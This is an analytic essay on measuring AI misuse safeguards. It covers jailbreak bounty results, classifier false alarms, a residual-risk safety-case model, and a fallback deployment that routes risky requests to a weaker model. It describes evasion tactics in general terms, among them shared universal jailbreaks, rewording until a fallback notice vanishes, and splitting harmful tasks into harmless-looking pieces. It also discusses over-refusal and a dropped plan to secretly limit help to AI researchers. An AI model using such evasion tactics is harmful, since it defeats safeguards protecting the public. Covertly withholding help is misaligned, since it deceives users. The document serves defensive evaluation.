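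All these calculations treat attempts as independent, but real attackers learn. In the seven-day public challenge, all four people who got past every question did so in the last two days, so Anthropic would have reported no successes if it had closed the challenge after five. If each had been equally likely to finish on any day, the chance of all four finishing in the last two would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%. The participants had probably learned from their earlier attempts, although the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may also have made them try harder.

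Attackers also share what they find. Suppose each of 10,000 attackers has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering a universal jailbreak. If they keep their methods to themselves, one of them will have a jailbreak on average. There is a 63% chance that at least one attacker finds a jailbreak, and if the first to succeed posts it online, all 10,000 can use it until the developer fixes the weakness. Sharing therefore raises the expected number of people with a working jailbreak from one to about 6,300.

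Because jailbreaks can be shared, the time until someone first discovers one and the time until it is fixed may matter more than the average attacker's chance of success. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invites people who have seen universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media and forums to report them. Such reports can shorten the time a shared jailbreak remains useful.

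Attempts depend on one another in other ways that favour the developer. By blocking variants of an attack and closing accounts, the developer can stop a real attacker long before the 300th attempt. Bounty hunters have permission to keep trying, so a bounty can make the safeguards look weaker than they would be against criminals. It can also make them look stronger, because the rewards may be too small to attract people who could gain more by using a jailbreak than by reporting it.

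### The cost to legitimate users

A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to start blocking. A lower cut-off stops more attacks but also more legitimate work. At the extreme, a system that blocks every request is perfectly robust but useless. Two developers with identical classifiers could therefore report block rates of 90% and 99% just by choosing different cut-offs.

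Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by first setting limits on false alarms, then choosing the cut-offs that caught the most attacks within those limits. For instance, they let their chemical-weapons system raise the model's refusal rate on one set of ordinary conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points. A robustness figure is much easier to interpret when the developer also publishes the false-alarm rate.

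Better classifiers can also reduce false alarms and stop more attacks at the same time. When Anthropic applied its newer training methods to the prototype's full range of weapons topics, the false-alarm rate fell from about 44% to 1.74%, and the classifiers stopped more of the recorded attacks. The improvement against attacks is less certain because nobody had designed those attacks to beat the new version. The production-grade system of 2026 refused 0.05% of traffic.

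Even a rate that low can seriously burden a small group. If 1% of requests concern biology and all the refusals fall among them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means that one biology request in twenty is refused. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. However, the 0.05% includes any harmful requests that the system was right to refuse, so the rate of over-refusal may be lower.

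False alarms are especially hard to avoid when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 78% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, the rates Zhang and colleagues reported for self-assessment. In a million conversations, it would flag 78 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the developer blocked everything flagged, more than 99% of the blocks would be mistakes. This is less of a problem for self-assessment because it scores conversations after the answer, to prioritize them for human review. A filter that interrupts people needs a much lower false-alarm rate.

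Some testers now use a single score to measure both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. *Toward a safer future* (December 2026), from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduces an index of this kind. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when common jailbreaks are used. A model can't top the index by refusing everything. But any single score depends on how many blocked harmless requests its designers would accept to stop one harmful answer, and the right number is surely higher for questions about engineering a virus than for questions about picking a lock.

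### Whether the effort is enough

More capable models don't automatically have stronger safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attack, and found that differences in scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and money developers put into them. A developer therefore has to measure resistance again for each new model.

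Even an exact measurement of how hard safeguards are to get around would not show whether they match the model's capabilities, because that also depends on how much time the model's help saves. With the same safeguards and the same red-team results, seven hours of expert work to get around them would be wasted if the model's help saved two hours, but worthwhile if it saved 38 working days, the lowest estimate from Anthropic's crop exercise.

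Prices have the same limitation. Clymer and colleagues' definition of a novice allows for a budget of just under $30,000, so the $14,000 bound for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak that a novice could afford, even though it is far higher than the $58 for Grok 4.5. Whether a novice would think it worth the money depends on what the model could do for them afterwards, which testers can't learn by counting failed jailbreaks.

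## Combining help and difficulty into an estimate of remaining risk

Safeguards that take seven hours of expert work, or $14,000, to get around would deter some attackers but not others. To estimate how much harm remains, a developer also needs to know how long an attack takes with the model's help and how long would-be attackers will keep trying. Clymer and colleagues combine all three in their example safety case of May 2025, which follows a hypothetical developer from its first safeguard tests to its decisions after release. Their method produces a figure the developer can compare with a limit, although some of the inputs are little better than guesses.

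### From red-team hours to expected harm

The developer first measures how hard the safeguards are to evade. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of an attack, and red-teamers try to get the model to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unsafeguarded model gives. Each red-teamer's results form an evasion-cost curve, which plots the number of requests answered against the time that person has spent trying to get past the safeguards. One person might get nothing for thirty hours, then find a jailbreak and get twenty answers in the next two hours.

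Account bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts allow for illegal methods that the testers can't try.

The next input is a time-cost curve, which shows how likely an attempt is to succeed after a given amount of time. Experts estimate one curve for attackers who don't have the model. They use tests of dangerous capabilities to estimate another for attackers who have the model without safeguards.

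Finally, experts estimate persistence, meaning how much time different attackers are willing to spend. Clymer and colleagues count someone as making an attempt only if they spend more than two weeks on it. The expected harm per year is then:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of how long attackers persist. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers.

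The developer calculates R with no model, with the unsafeguarded model and with the safeguarded model, changing only p(t). The safeguarded model's curve is the unsafeguarded curve with each point delayed by the time that evasion takes. Suppose an attacker makes five requests a day and would have a 3% chance of success after 100 requests, or 20 days. If getting those 100 requests past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker doesn't reach 3% until day 60. Safeguards reduce risk in this calculation because some attackers will have given up by then.

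### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, each attempt has a fixed length instead of a curve. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to carry out a certain attack, and 5% of those who finish an attempt succeed. The longer an attempt takes, the more people give up.

| Situation | Length of attempt | Share who persist | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
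| No model | 24 months | 1% | 0.5 |
| Model without safeguards | 6 months | 10% | 5 |
| Model with safeguards that add 12 months | 18 months | 2% | 1 |
| Stronger model without safeguards | 2 months | 20% | 10 |
| Stronger model with the same safeguards | 14 months | 4% | 2 |

The original model saves an attacker 18 months, but getting past its safeguards takes 12, so the attacker still saves six months. The developer's model adds an average of 0.5 successes a year to the 0.5 that would have happened anyway.

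The stronger model's safeguards are as hard to get around as the weaker model's, so a red-team report would show no change. They also prevent the same share of successes, 80%. But the expected number of successes doubles from 1 to 2, and the number that the model adds triples from 0.5 to 1.5. A developer that reported only the share of attacks prevented would miss both increases.

To get back to one success a year, the developer has to make the attempt take 18 months again, so evasion must take 16 months instead of 12. To remove the uplift altogether, evasion must take 22 months, which is all the time the stronger model saves. More generally, on the offset reading, if an attack takes t₀ months without the model and t₁ months with it, the safeguards offset the model's help when evasion takes at least t₀ − t₁ months.

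For each month that a better model saves the attacker, the developer therefore has to make the safeguards take a month longer to evade. This requirement is limited, because no model can save more than the 24 months that the attack takes without one.

Both results assume, as Clymer and colleagues do, that the model affects risk only by saving time. If it also raised the success rate from 5% to 10% among those who persist, 22 months of evasion would no longer be enough. Ten people would still persist for the full 24 months, but on average one would succeed instead of 0.5.

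The example also assumes that evasion takes a fixed amount of effort, as it would for an attacker who finds one universal jailbreak and keeps using it. In Clymer and colleagues' full model, the effort depends on the number of requests. Suppose every request takes the same effort to get past the safeguards, and the stronger model can do the job with a third as many requests. Evasion then takes 4 months instead of 12, the whole attempt takes 6 months, and the expected number of successes rises to 5. A more capable model can thus reduce the time needed to evade the same safeguards, simply because an attacker needs to make fewer requests.

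### From the estimate to a safety case

An estimate made before release can soon be out of date, so Clymer and colleagues place theirs inside a larger argument. The developer has to defend the claim that its model doesn't add more risk than the limit T. Three claims support it:

- The model can't push risk above T except by helping novices along the route to harm that the developer has studied.
- As long as the developer keeps its safeguards and follows its procedures, the risk from that route stays below T.
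- The safeguards will remain in place and effective for as long as the model is available.

Most of the evidence concerns the middle claim. Red-teamers keep attacking the safeguards after release, and they can use any jailbreaks they find on social media or buy on black markets. The developer updates its estimate as they work and forecasts the risk a month ahead. If the forecast exceeds T, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. A developer that satisfies the safety case one month could therefore fail it the next, even if it has changed nothing.

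Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, but they test it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass T, because attackers still have a lot of work to do after they get the model's help.

That delay shrinks as models improve. In the worked example, suppose an attacker starts on the day somebody posts a jailbreak and the developer fixes it a month later. By then, the attacker will have done a sixth of the work with the original model, or half with the stronger one. A developer may therefore have to respond to jailbreaks faster with each new model, even if its safeguards are no easier to break.

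A month is far too long when an attack takes only a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work, and say that their method is hard to justify when a small number of requests can cause significant harm. This limitation is serious for cyberattacks, because an intruder who needs only one exploit could finish before the developer confirms that the jailbreak is real.

### Testing the inputs

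Red-teaming can improve the estimate of how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, but even perfect tests would not show how many attackers are willing to make that effort. If 5% of attackers in the worked example were willing to spend 18 months, instead of 2%, the safeguarded model would lead to 2.5 successes a year instead of 1.

The number of people who would try is just as hard to estimate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the risk that individuals or very small groups will engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. It estimates how many would try from rough comparisons, including past attempts to get unconventional weapons, plots to assassinate US presidents, and suicides by pilots. For people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, the estimate is about 0.3 attempts per million capable people per year.

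Righetti then considers an AI system that enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the system would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. His 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without the system and 0.15% to 13% with it. If a developer had set its limit at 2% a year, the central estimate would be half that limit, but the top of the range would be more than six times it.

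Clymer and colleagues also assume a fixed number of attempts per year. Righetti thinks more people might try once they know AI makes success more likely, so he doubles the rate of attempts by science graduates. In his model, raising only these graduates' success rate in the laboratory to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to one in a million leaves them below 33,000. Because the two effects multiply, raising both takes the figure above 100,000.

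Averages can also hide a few attackers who matter more than the rest. Suppose two of the 1,000 people in the worked example are trained microbiologists who never give up and succeed half the time. They add one expected success a year in every row of the table. The original model with its safeguards then leads to about two successes instead of one, and the total stays at one or more however hard the safeguards are to evade.

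Righetti's figures suggest that this problem is smaller for the risk that AI adds than for the total. Multiplied together, his central estimates imply that when nobody has AI help, people with doctorates in laboratory biology account for roughly 70% of expected attempts by capable people, although they make up less than 0.1% of the population he considers. But people with less training account for nearly 90% of the attempts that AI adds. This supports Clymer and colleagues' decision to concentrate on novices, provided Righetti is right that AI would only double the experts' success rate in the laboratory.

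Rare events also account for most of the damage. In most of the estimates Righetti compares, such an epidemic kills between 1 million and 4.5 million people on average. If he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. D therefore depends heavily on disasters for which there is hardly any evidence.

The calculation also treats attempts as independent, an assumption that fails if attackers share a universal jailbreak. In the worked example, each attacker spends 12 months on evasion. If one of them posts a working method, the others need almost no time for evasion, and the expected number of successes rises from 1 towards 5, or from 2 towards 10 with the stronger model. Timm and colleagues' dollar figures have the same limitation, because they estimate what the search costs a single attacker.

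Clymer and colleagues rely on a quick response to limit this damage. Their hypothetical developer pays people to report jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice could afford them, and retrains its safeguards every 24 hours. These measures should help with jailbreaks that circulate widely, but less with one that a small group keeps to itself. The simulation also assumes that a newly released jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak makes the news.

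The curves for novices don't fit funded teams either. A novice has to get past the safeguards and do the laboratory work, so the two times add up. A team can give the two jobs to different people, so in the worked example, 12 months of evasion and 6 months of other work could overlap and take 12 months in total. Hiring more people to look for jailbreaks could shorten this further. If the model also helps such teams, the developer needs separate curves for them, based on a red team with similar resources.

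### How far caution can compensate

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They admit that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make each one conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. For example, their red-teamers are more skilled than the average novice and can attempt the easiest requests first, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order.

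This is a good reply for the red-team results, but it is less convincing for persistence, because nobody can be sure which figure would be cautious enough. Caution also compounds when a calculation multiplies its inputs, so a developer that doubled four of them to be safe would get an estimate sixteen times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations which are too conservative may "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

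They also argue that an uncertain risk model is generally more useful than none. This is most persuasive when the developer uses the risk model for comparisons. The 22 months needed to remove the stronger model's uplift and the 16 months needed to return to the original level of risk don't depend on how many attackers there are, how long they persist or how much damage they do. A developer has to guess those figures only to estimate the level of risk itself, so it can be much more confident that a new model needs stronger safeguards than it can be that the old safeguards were good enough.

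### Other ways to make the argument

Clymer and colleagues built their method on five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is enough. The institute wants third parties to gather or check the evidence. A developer could follow every step and still choose a weak requirement. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute says the remaining challenge is deciding what to measure and which thresholds correspond to a given level of risk. It presents its staff's work with Clymer as one possible solution.

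Google DeepMind's approach depends less on a single estimate. Shah and colleagues distinguish an inability case, in which the developer relies on the model's limits, from a control case, in which the developer relies on safeguards.

Red-teamers test a control case by picking out the assumptions it depends on and looking for examples where those assumptions fail. One assumption might be that a classifier will notice questions about how to formulate a biological weapon. Because real attackers may put in more effort than red-teamers, the developer gives the red-teamers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. When an assumption fails, the developer learns what to repair but not how much risk the weakness created. According to Shah and colleagues, the methods for turning such tests into a number that could settle a release decision are "underdeveloped".

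The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers have since begun exploring models of residual risk. The models combine data on how hard the safeguards are to evade with expert estimates of attackers' resources and persistence. Researchers can then vary each input to see which ones affect the result most.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which experts used a model's results on a hacking benchmark to estimate probabilities for cyberattacks. For example, an expert who learns that the model can solve a certain task might raise their estimate of an attacker's chance of successfully writing malware by 5%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes prompts for having language models play the experts, with a warning to the models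 that they have been overconfident. Using language models this way could make it easier to repeat the estimates for every new model, but it provides no new evidence about attackers.

### What experts expect safeguards to achieve

Experts can also estimate the final risk directly. In 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if protective measures were also in place.

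By these figures, the measures would remove about 90% of the increase, but they included much more than a developer's filters. The experts assumed that frontier models had safeguards against jailbreaks, that developers had to keep the weights private, and that major economies required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% applies to all these measures together, so it doesn't show what a developer's own safeguards would achieve.

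Forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a later survey of 77 forecasters, conducted alongside the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The median estimate for a similar outbreak was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a difference of at least a factor of 200. After learning that the trial had found no significant uplift, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%.

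Parry and colleagues also report that the median forecast for an outbreak would rise to 0.7% if 25% of novices with models completed the core tasks in a future trial, against 5% without them. A fivefold improvement in the laboratory would therefore only about double the forecast risk. This is a reason not to multiply a baseline risk by the uplift from a trial, since an attacker also faces obstacles that the trial leaves out.

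Experts have been poor at predicting AI capabilities, too. Most of those in the 2025 survey thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The survey still shows that informed people expect safeguards to matter, but its forecasts are weak evidence for any particular level of risk.

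### Who should set the limit

Even with a precise estimate, somebody has to choose T before the developer can decide whether to release the model. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that there is no consensus or clear framework for deciding what level of risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers convert the qualitative risk levels in their frameworks into numbers, but they don't propose any.

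Whoever sets the limit also has to specify whether it covers the total risk or, as in Clymer and colleagues' calculation, only the risk that the developer's model adds. If a rival already offered an equally capable model without safeguards, the starting point in the worked example could be 5 successes a year. The total would then exceed a limit of 1 before the developer released anything, but the developer could meet a limit of 1 on added risk even with weak safeguards.

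A developer knows its model best, which is a reason to let it produce the estimate. It is a much weaker reason to let it choose the limit, because the developer earns the revenue while other people bear most of the harm. Developers acting separately also can't control the total risk. If ten each accept an added 0.1% chance of an epidemic per year, together they add about 1%, more than three times the median expert's baseline.

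A public body could set a limit on risk for the whole industry and divide it among developers. It would still depend on them for much of the evidence, and it might relax the limit to help its own country's companies. But developers' technical expertise doesn't specially qualify them to decide how much risk the public should bear, and voters can at least hold a government responsible for its choice.

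There is a reasonable case for counting benefits as well as harms. A model that helps scientists develop vaccines might prevent more deaths than it causes, and a limit that ignored this could keep it off the market. Righetti expresses harms in dollars, which allows them to be compared with benefits. Using an official US figure of about $8.75 million per life, he values the 12,000 additional deaths a year in his central estimate at roughly $100 billion.

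Weighing a model's benefits against the deaths it may cause is difficult because the people who benefit may not be the ones who die, and because the developer has an interest in overstating the benefits. The number of deaths is also uncertain. Benefits just large enough to offset the 14,000 expected deaths a year in Righetti's central estimate would offset less than a twentieth of the 305,000 at the top of his range.

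A model's total benefits may justify releasing it instead of withholding it, but they can't justify leaving out a safeguard that would preserve most of those benefits. To decide whether to include a safeguard, the developer should compare the harm it prevents with the legitimate work it blocks.

One compromise would be to set a ceiling on risk that no benefit can override, and to weigh benefits against risks only below it. British nuclear regulation sets separate figures for unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk, which leaves room for this kind of judgement between the two.

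## Releasing a strong model with its dangerous skills withheld

Setting a ceiling on risk requires choosing a number, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published one. A developer can avoid choosing a number by aiming for equivalence, meaning that a new model helps attackers no more than a weaker model the developer already accepts. Anthropic tried something close to this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which routes risky requests to a weaker model.

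### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

In April, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so much more capable than earlier models. The model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before offering any Mythos-class model widely.

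In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations and repeated that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had the safeguards that a general release would need. It released Fable 5 one week later.

Organisations that already had Mythos Preview could use the new model without its cyber safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Everyone else got Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests to help build rival frontier models and for distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers, as well as for cyber, biology and chemistry requests.

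Anthropic modelled the cyber safeguards on its second-generation Constitutional Classifiers, in which a probe checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's apps fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 automatically. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal by default but can choose the fallback instead.

### How fallback changes the question

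Perfect detection would leave an attacker with only Opus 4.8, so Anthropic just has to show that its detection is accurate and that Opus 4.8 is acceptable. It doesn't need to estimate how much harm the stronger model could do.

How accurate the detection has to be depends on the gap between the two models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials on a set of known Firefox flaws, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. If the classifiers catch a share d of attempts and miss the rest completely, the attacker's expected success rate is:

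d × 8.8% + (1 − d) × 88.4%

If the classifiers catch 99% of attempts, the attacker achieves 9.6%, barely more than Opus 4.8 alone. If they catch 80%, the attacker achieves 24.7%, nearly three times as much as Opus 4.8 alone. To keep the attacker within one percentage point of Opus 4.8, the classifiers have to catch about 98.7% of attempts.

On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, the two models scored 83.8% and 78.1%. Catching about 82.5% of attempts would be enough on this test. With fallback, "keeping pace" therefore has a fairly definite meaning: detection has to improve as the gap between the strong model and its substitute widens. A classifier that was accurate enough for one model may not be accurate enough for the next, even if nobody has found a new way around it.

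Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. It inferred this from how reliably the classifiers fired during its capability tests, and didn't report separate cyber scores for Fable 5. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in building an exploit, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs.

None of those runs tried to evade the safeguards, so they show what happens when an attacker asks openly. OpenAI had judged a similar check flawed and dropped it. The classifiers took an average of 27 turns to flag an ExploitBench run. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber tests when the system blocked it outright. With fallback, however, the weaker model might be able to build on whatever the stronger one had done before the handover.

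The weaker model also has to be acceptable, and it can be harmful even if it is already on sale. Anthropic built an automated attacker that got Opus 4.8, with its usual safeguards on, to complete 57% of a set of short offensive tasks. The substitute can also change. By August, Fable 5 was sending biology requests to the newer Claude Opus 5. If each new Opus model becomes the reference for the next Fable, the accepted level of risk can gradually rise, much as Williams and colleagues feared.

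For biology, Anthropic based the release on a judgement about residual risk rather than a claim of equivalence. It considered the risk of catastrophe from new kinds of chemical and biological weapon to be low, but higher than for any of its previous models. One reason is that fallback doesn't protect against theft. Anthropic thought that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without the safeguards.

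### What testers found before release

Anthropic expected the cyber safeguards to hold for several days against continuous attack by top red-teamers. This is the closest it came to stating a pass mark, though it published the figure only with the release. Most testers worked on tasks that earlier Opus models could usually complete, so that a failure to complete one would show that the safeguards had worked, not that the task was too hard.

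| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single cyber questions; later, some multi-step attacks, but not whole long tasks reliably |
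| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, and about five on another technique | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

The 1,000 hours of public bounty testing are weaker evidence than they seem. Participants attacked Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier as Fable 5 but a different probe, so the result may not fully carry over. They also couldn't automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, and the fall from 57% on Opus 4.8 to 5% on Fable 5 is good evidence that the new safeguards were much stronger.

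The UK institute's result is the most worrying, because its testers made progress within hours and were still working on a stronger attack when Anthropic released the model. The institute cautioned that the time its testers took doesn't measure how robust the safeguards are, since they had to adapt their methods to long tasks during a compressed test. But the same caution applies to the lack of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic knew that good testers hadn't found one yet, but it didn't know whether they would need much longer.

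Ordinary users lost little. The safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and *Behold Mythos!* notes that Fable 5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's general ability index even with fallback switched on. Biologists lost much more, because most of their requests went to Opus 4.8.

### The Amazon report

Within days, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the examples hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

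Researchers at Amazon reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Their report led the US government to impose export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

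Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the researchers got past the filter without breaking the model's equivalence to Opus 4.8, because an attacker would have gained nothing that Opus 4.8 couldn't provide.

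That comparison covers only the flaws in the report, and a method that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones. Anthropic responds that it deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so a minor jailbreak gets only those requests through. It says that all the jailbreaks reported by then were of this sort. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reports this figure. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

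Anthropic's defence also used a different baseline. The system card had compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic applied a marginal-risk standard, saying that its safeguards made the risks comparable to those of models "already deployed across the industry".

In July, Anthropic made the moving baseline explicit in a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores zero if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The same jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

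This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first. But as a condition for release, it has the same weakness as any post-AI baseline, because the standard shifts when competitors release new models.

### When looser safeguards still match

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards. In its own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology blocked so that people in other fields could use it weeks or months earlier. After launch, it rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and forbidden content, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier.

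Fable 5 could now help users interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and could give doctors more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, as Constantin (2026) also noted in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic acknowledged that this still left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

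Fable 5 was as capable as before, so whether its looser safeguards still matched it depends on which requests the classifier stopped catching. Suppose the classifier had been redirecting 1,000 biology requests a day, ten of them harmful. An 85% cut reduces the total to 150, whether or not all ten harmful requests are still among them. If they are, the developer has improved its targeting and an attacker gains nothing. If only seven are, three harmful requests a day now reach the stronger model, and the developer has lowered its standard.

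Anthropic's choice of what to unblock suggests better targeting, because someone trying to build a weapon gains little from an explanation of a cholesterol test. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use research. But it published no figures for how many of these the old and new classifiers miss, so outsiders can't confirm that the standard stayed the same.

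Anthropic says the safety margin helps against jailbreaks because a lightly disguised request may still fall inside it. With a narrower margin, an attacker would need less disguise, so a classifier could catch every undisguised harmful request, as before, and still be easier to get around. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to repeat its red-teaming on the new version and compare the results.

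### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic loosened a safeguard when it released the more capable Fable 5.1 on 1 September, even though it reported that the new model matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on its cyber tests. Fable 5.1 would now look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's classifiers had often blocked. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, programmers using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to test its defences), writing exploits and scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to Opus models.

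There is a good case for drawing the line there, because defenders depend on finding flaws, and in Epoch AI's review Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in writing exploits. But the change did more than improve the targeting of the safeguards. Anthropic had said in July that it aimed to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find, and the September announcement doesn't mention that limit. Without it, Fable 5.1 is no longer equivalent to a weaker model at finding flaws. The case for releasing it then rests on defenders gaining more than attackers, which may well be true, rather than on safeguards that match the model's capabilities.

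Mythos 5.1 was also more capable than Mythos 5 in biology, but Anthropic kept the same restrictions on research because the model remained below the policy's next threshold. This resembles the upgrade case, in which a developer replaces its model but keeps the same safeguards. Fallback reduces the danger, since an attacker whose requests go to an Opus model gains nothing from a better Mythos, but an attacker who gets past the classifier now gets help from a more capable model.

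In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described one model under two names, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on the public version. By then, Anthropic had also expanded the programmes that give vetted users access to the other version.

### Harmful work in harmless pieces

Fallback works only if the classifiers recognise a harmful request, so an attacker has good reason to split the work into requests that look harmless. The person attacking the hospital could ask Fable 5 to explain some login code, then to write a test for unusual inputs, and give the suspicious remainder to a model with weaker safeguards. The attacker would get the strong model's help with the hard parts without asking it for an exploit.

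Anthropic tested part of this. Its automated attacker, which could break tasks into smaller chunks, completed only 5% of the tasks on Fable 5. The company 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware from the protected system and failed. It found that the classifiers detected the overall pattern once enough pieces had appeared together. These results are encouraging about attacks within one conversation, but they are weaker evidence about an attacker who spreads the pieces over many accounts and several companies' models.

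Notifying users when a weaker model has taken over may also help an attacker, who can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. Hiding the switch would remove this signal but also deceive honest users. Anthropic at first planned to limit Fable 5's help with frontier AI development without telling the user. It dropped the secrecy within two days of launch after a public outcry (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

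### Trusted access and the people shut out

These safeguards burden defenders and biologists the most. An answer from Opus is better than a refusal, but a poor substitute on tasks where Opus is as far behind the stronger model as it was on the Firefox test. Anthropic's main response is trusted access, under which it judges the person making the requests instead of each request. This suits dual-use work well, because a security tester can show proof of employment and authorisation, which an intruder usually can't.

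Anthropic also lifts only the safeguards that would interfere with a user's work. Under the plan it announced at launch, approved biologists would get the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber ones. Someone who stole a biologist's account could misuse it for biology but would still face the cyber classifiers.

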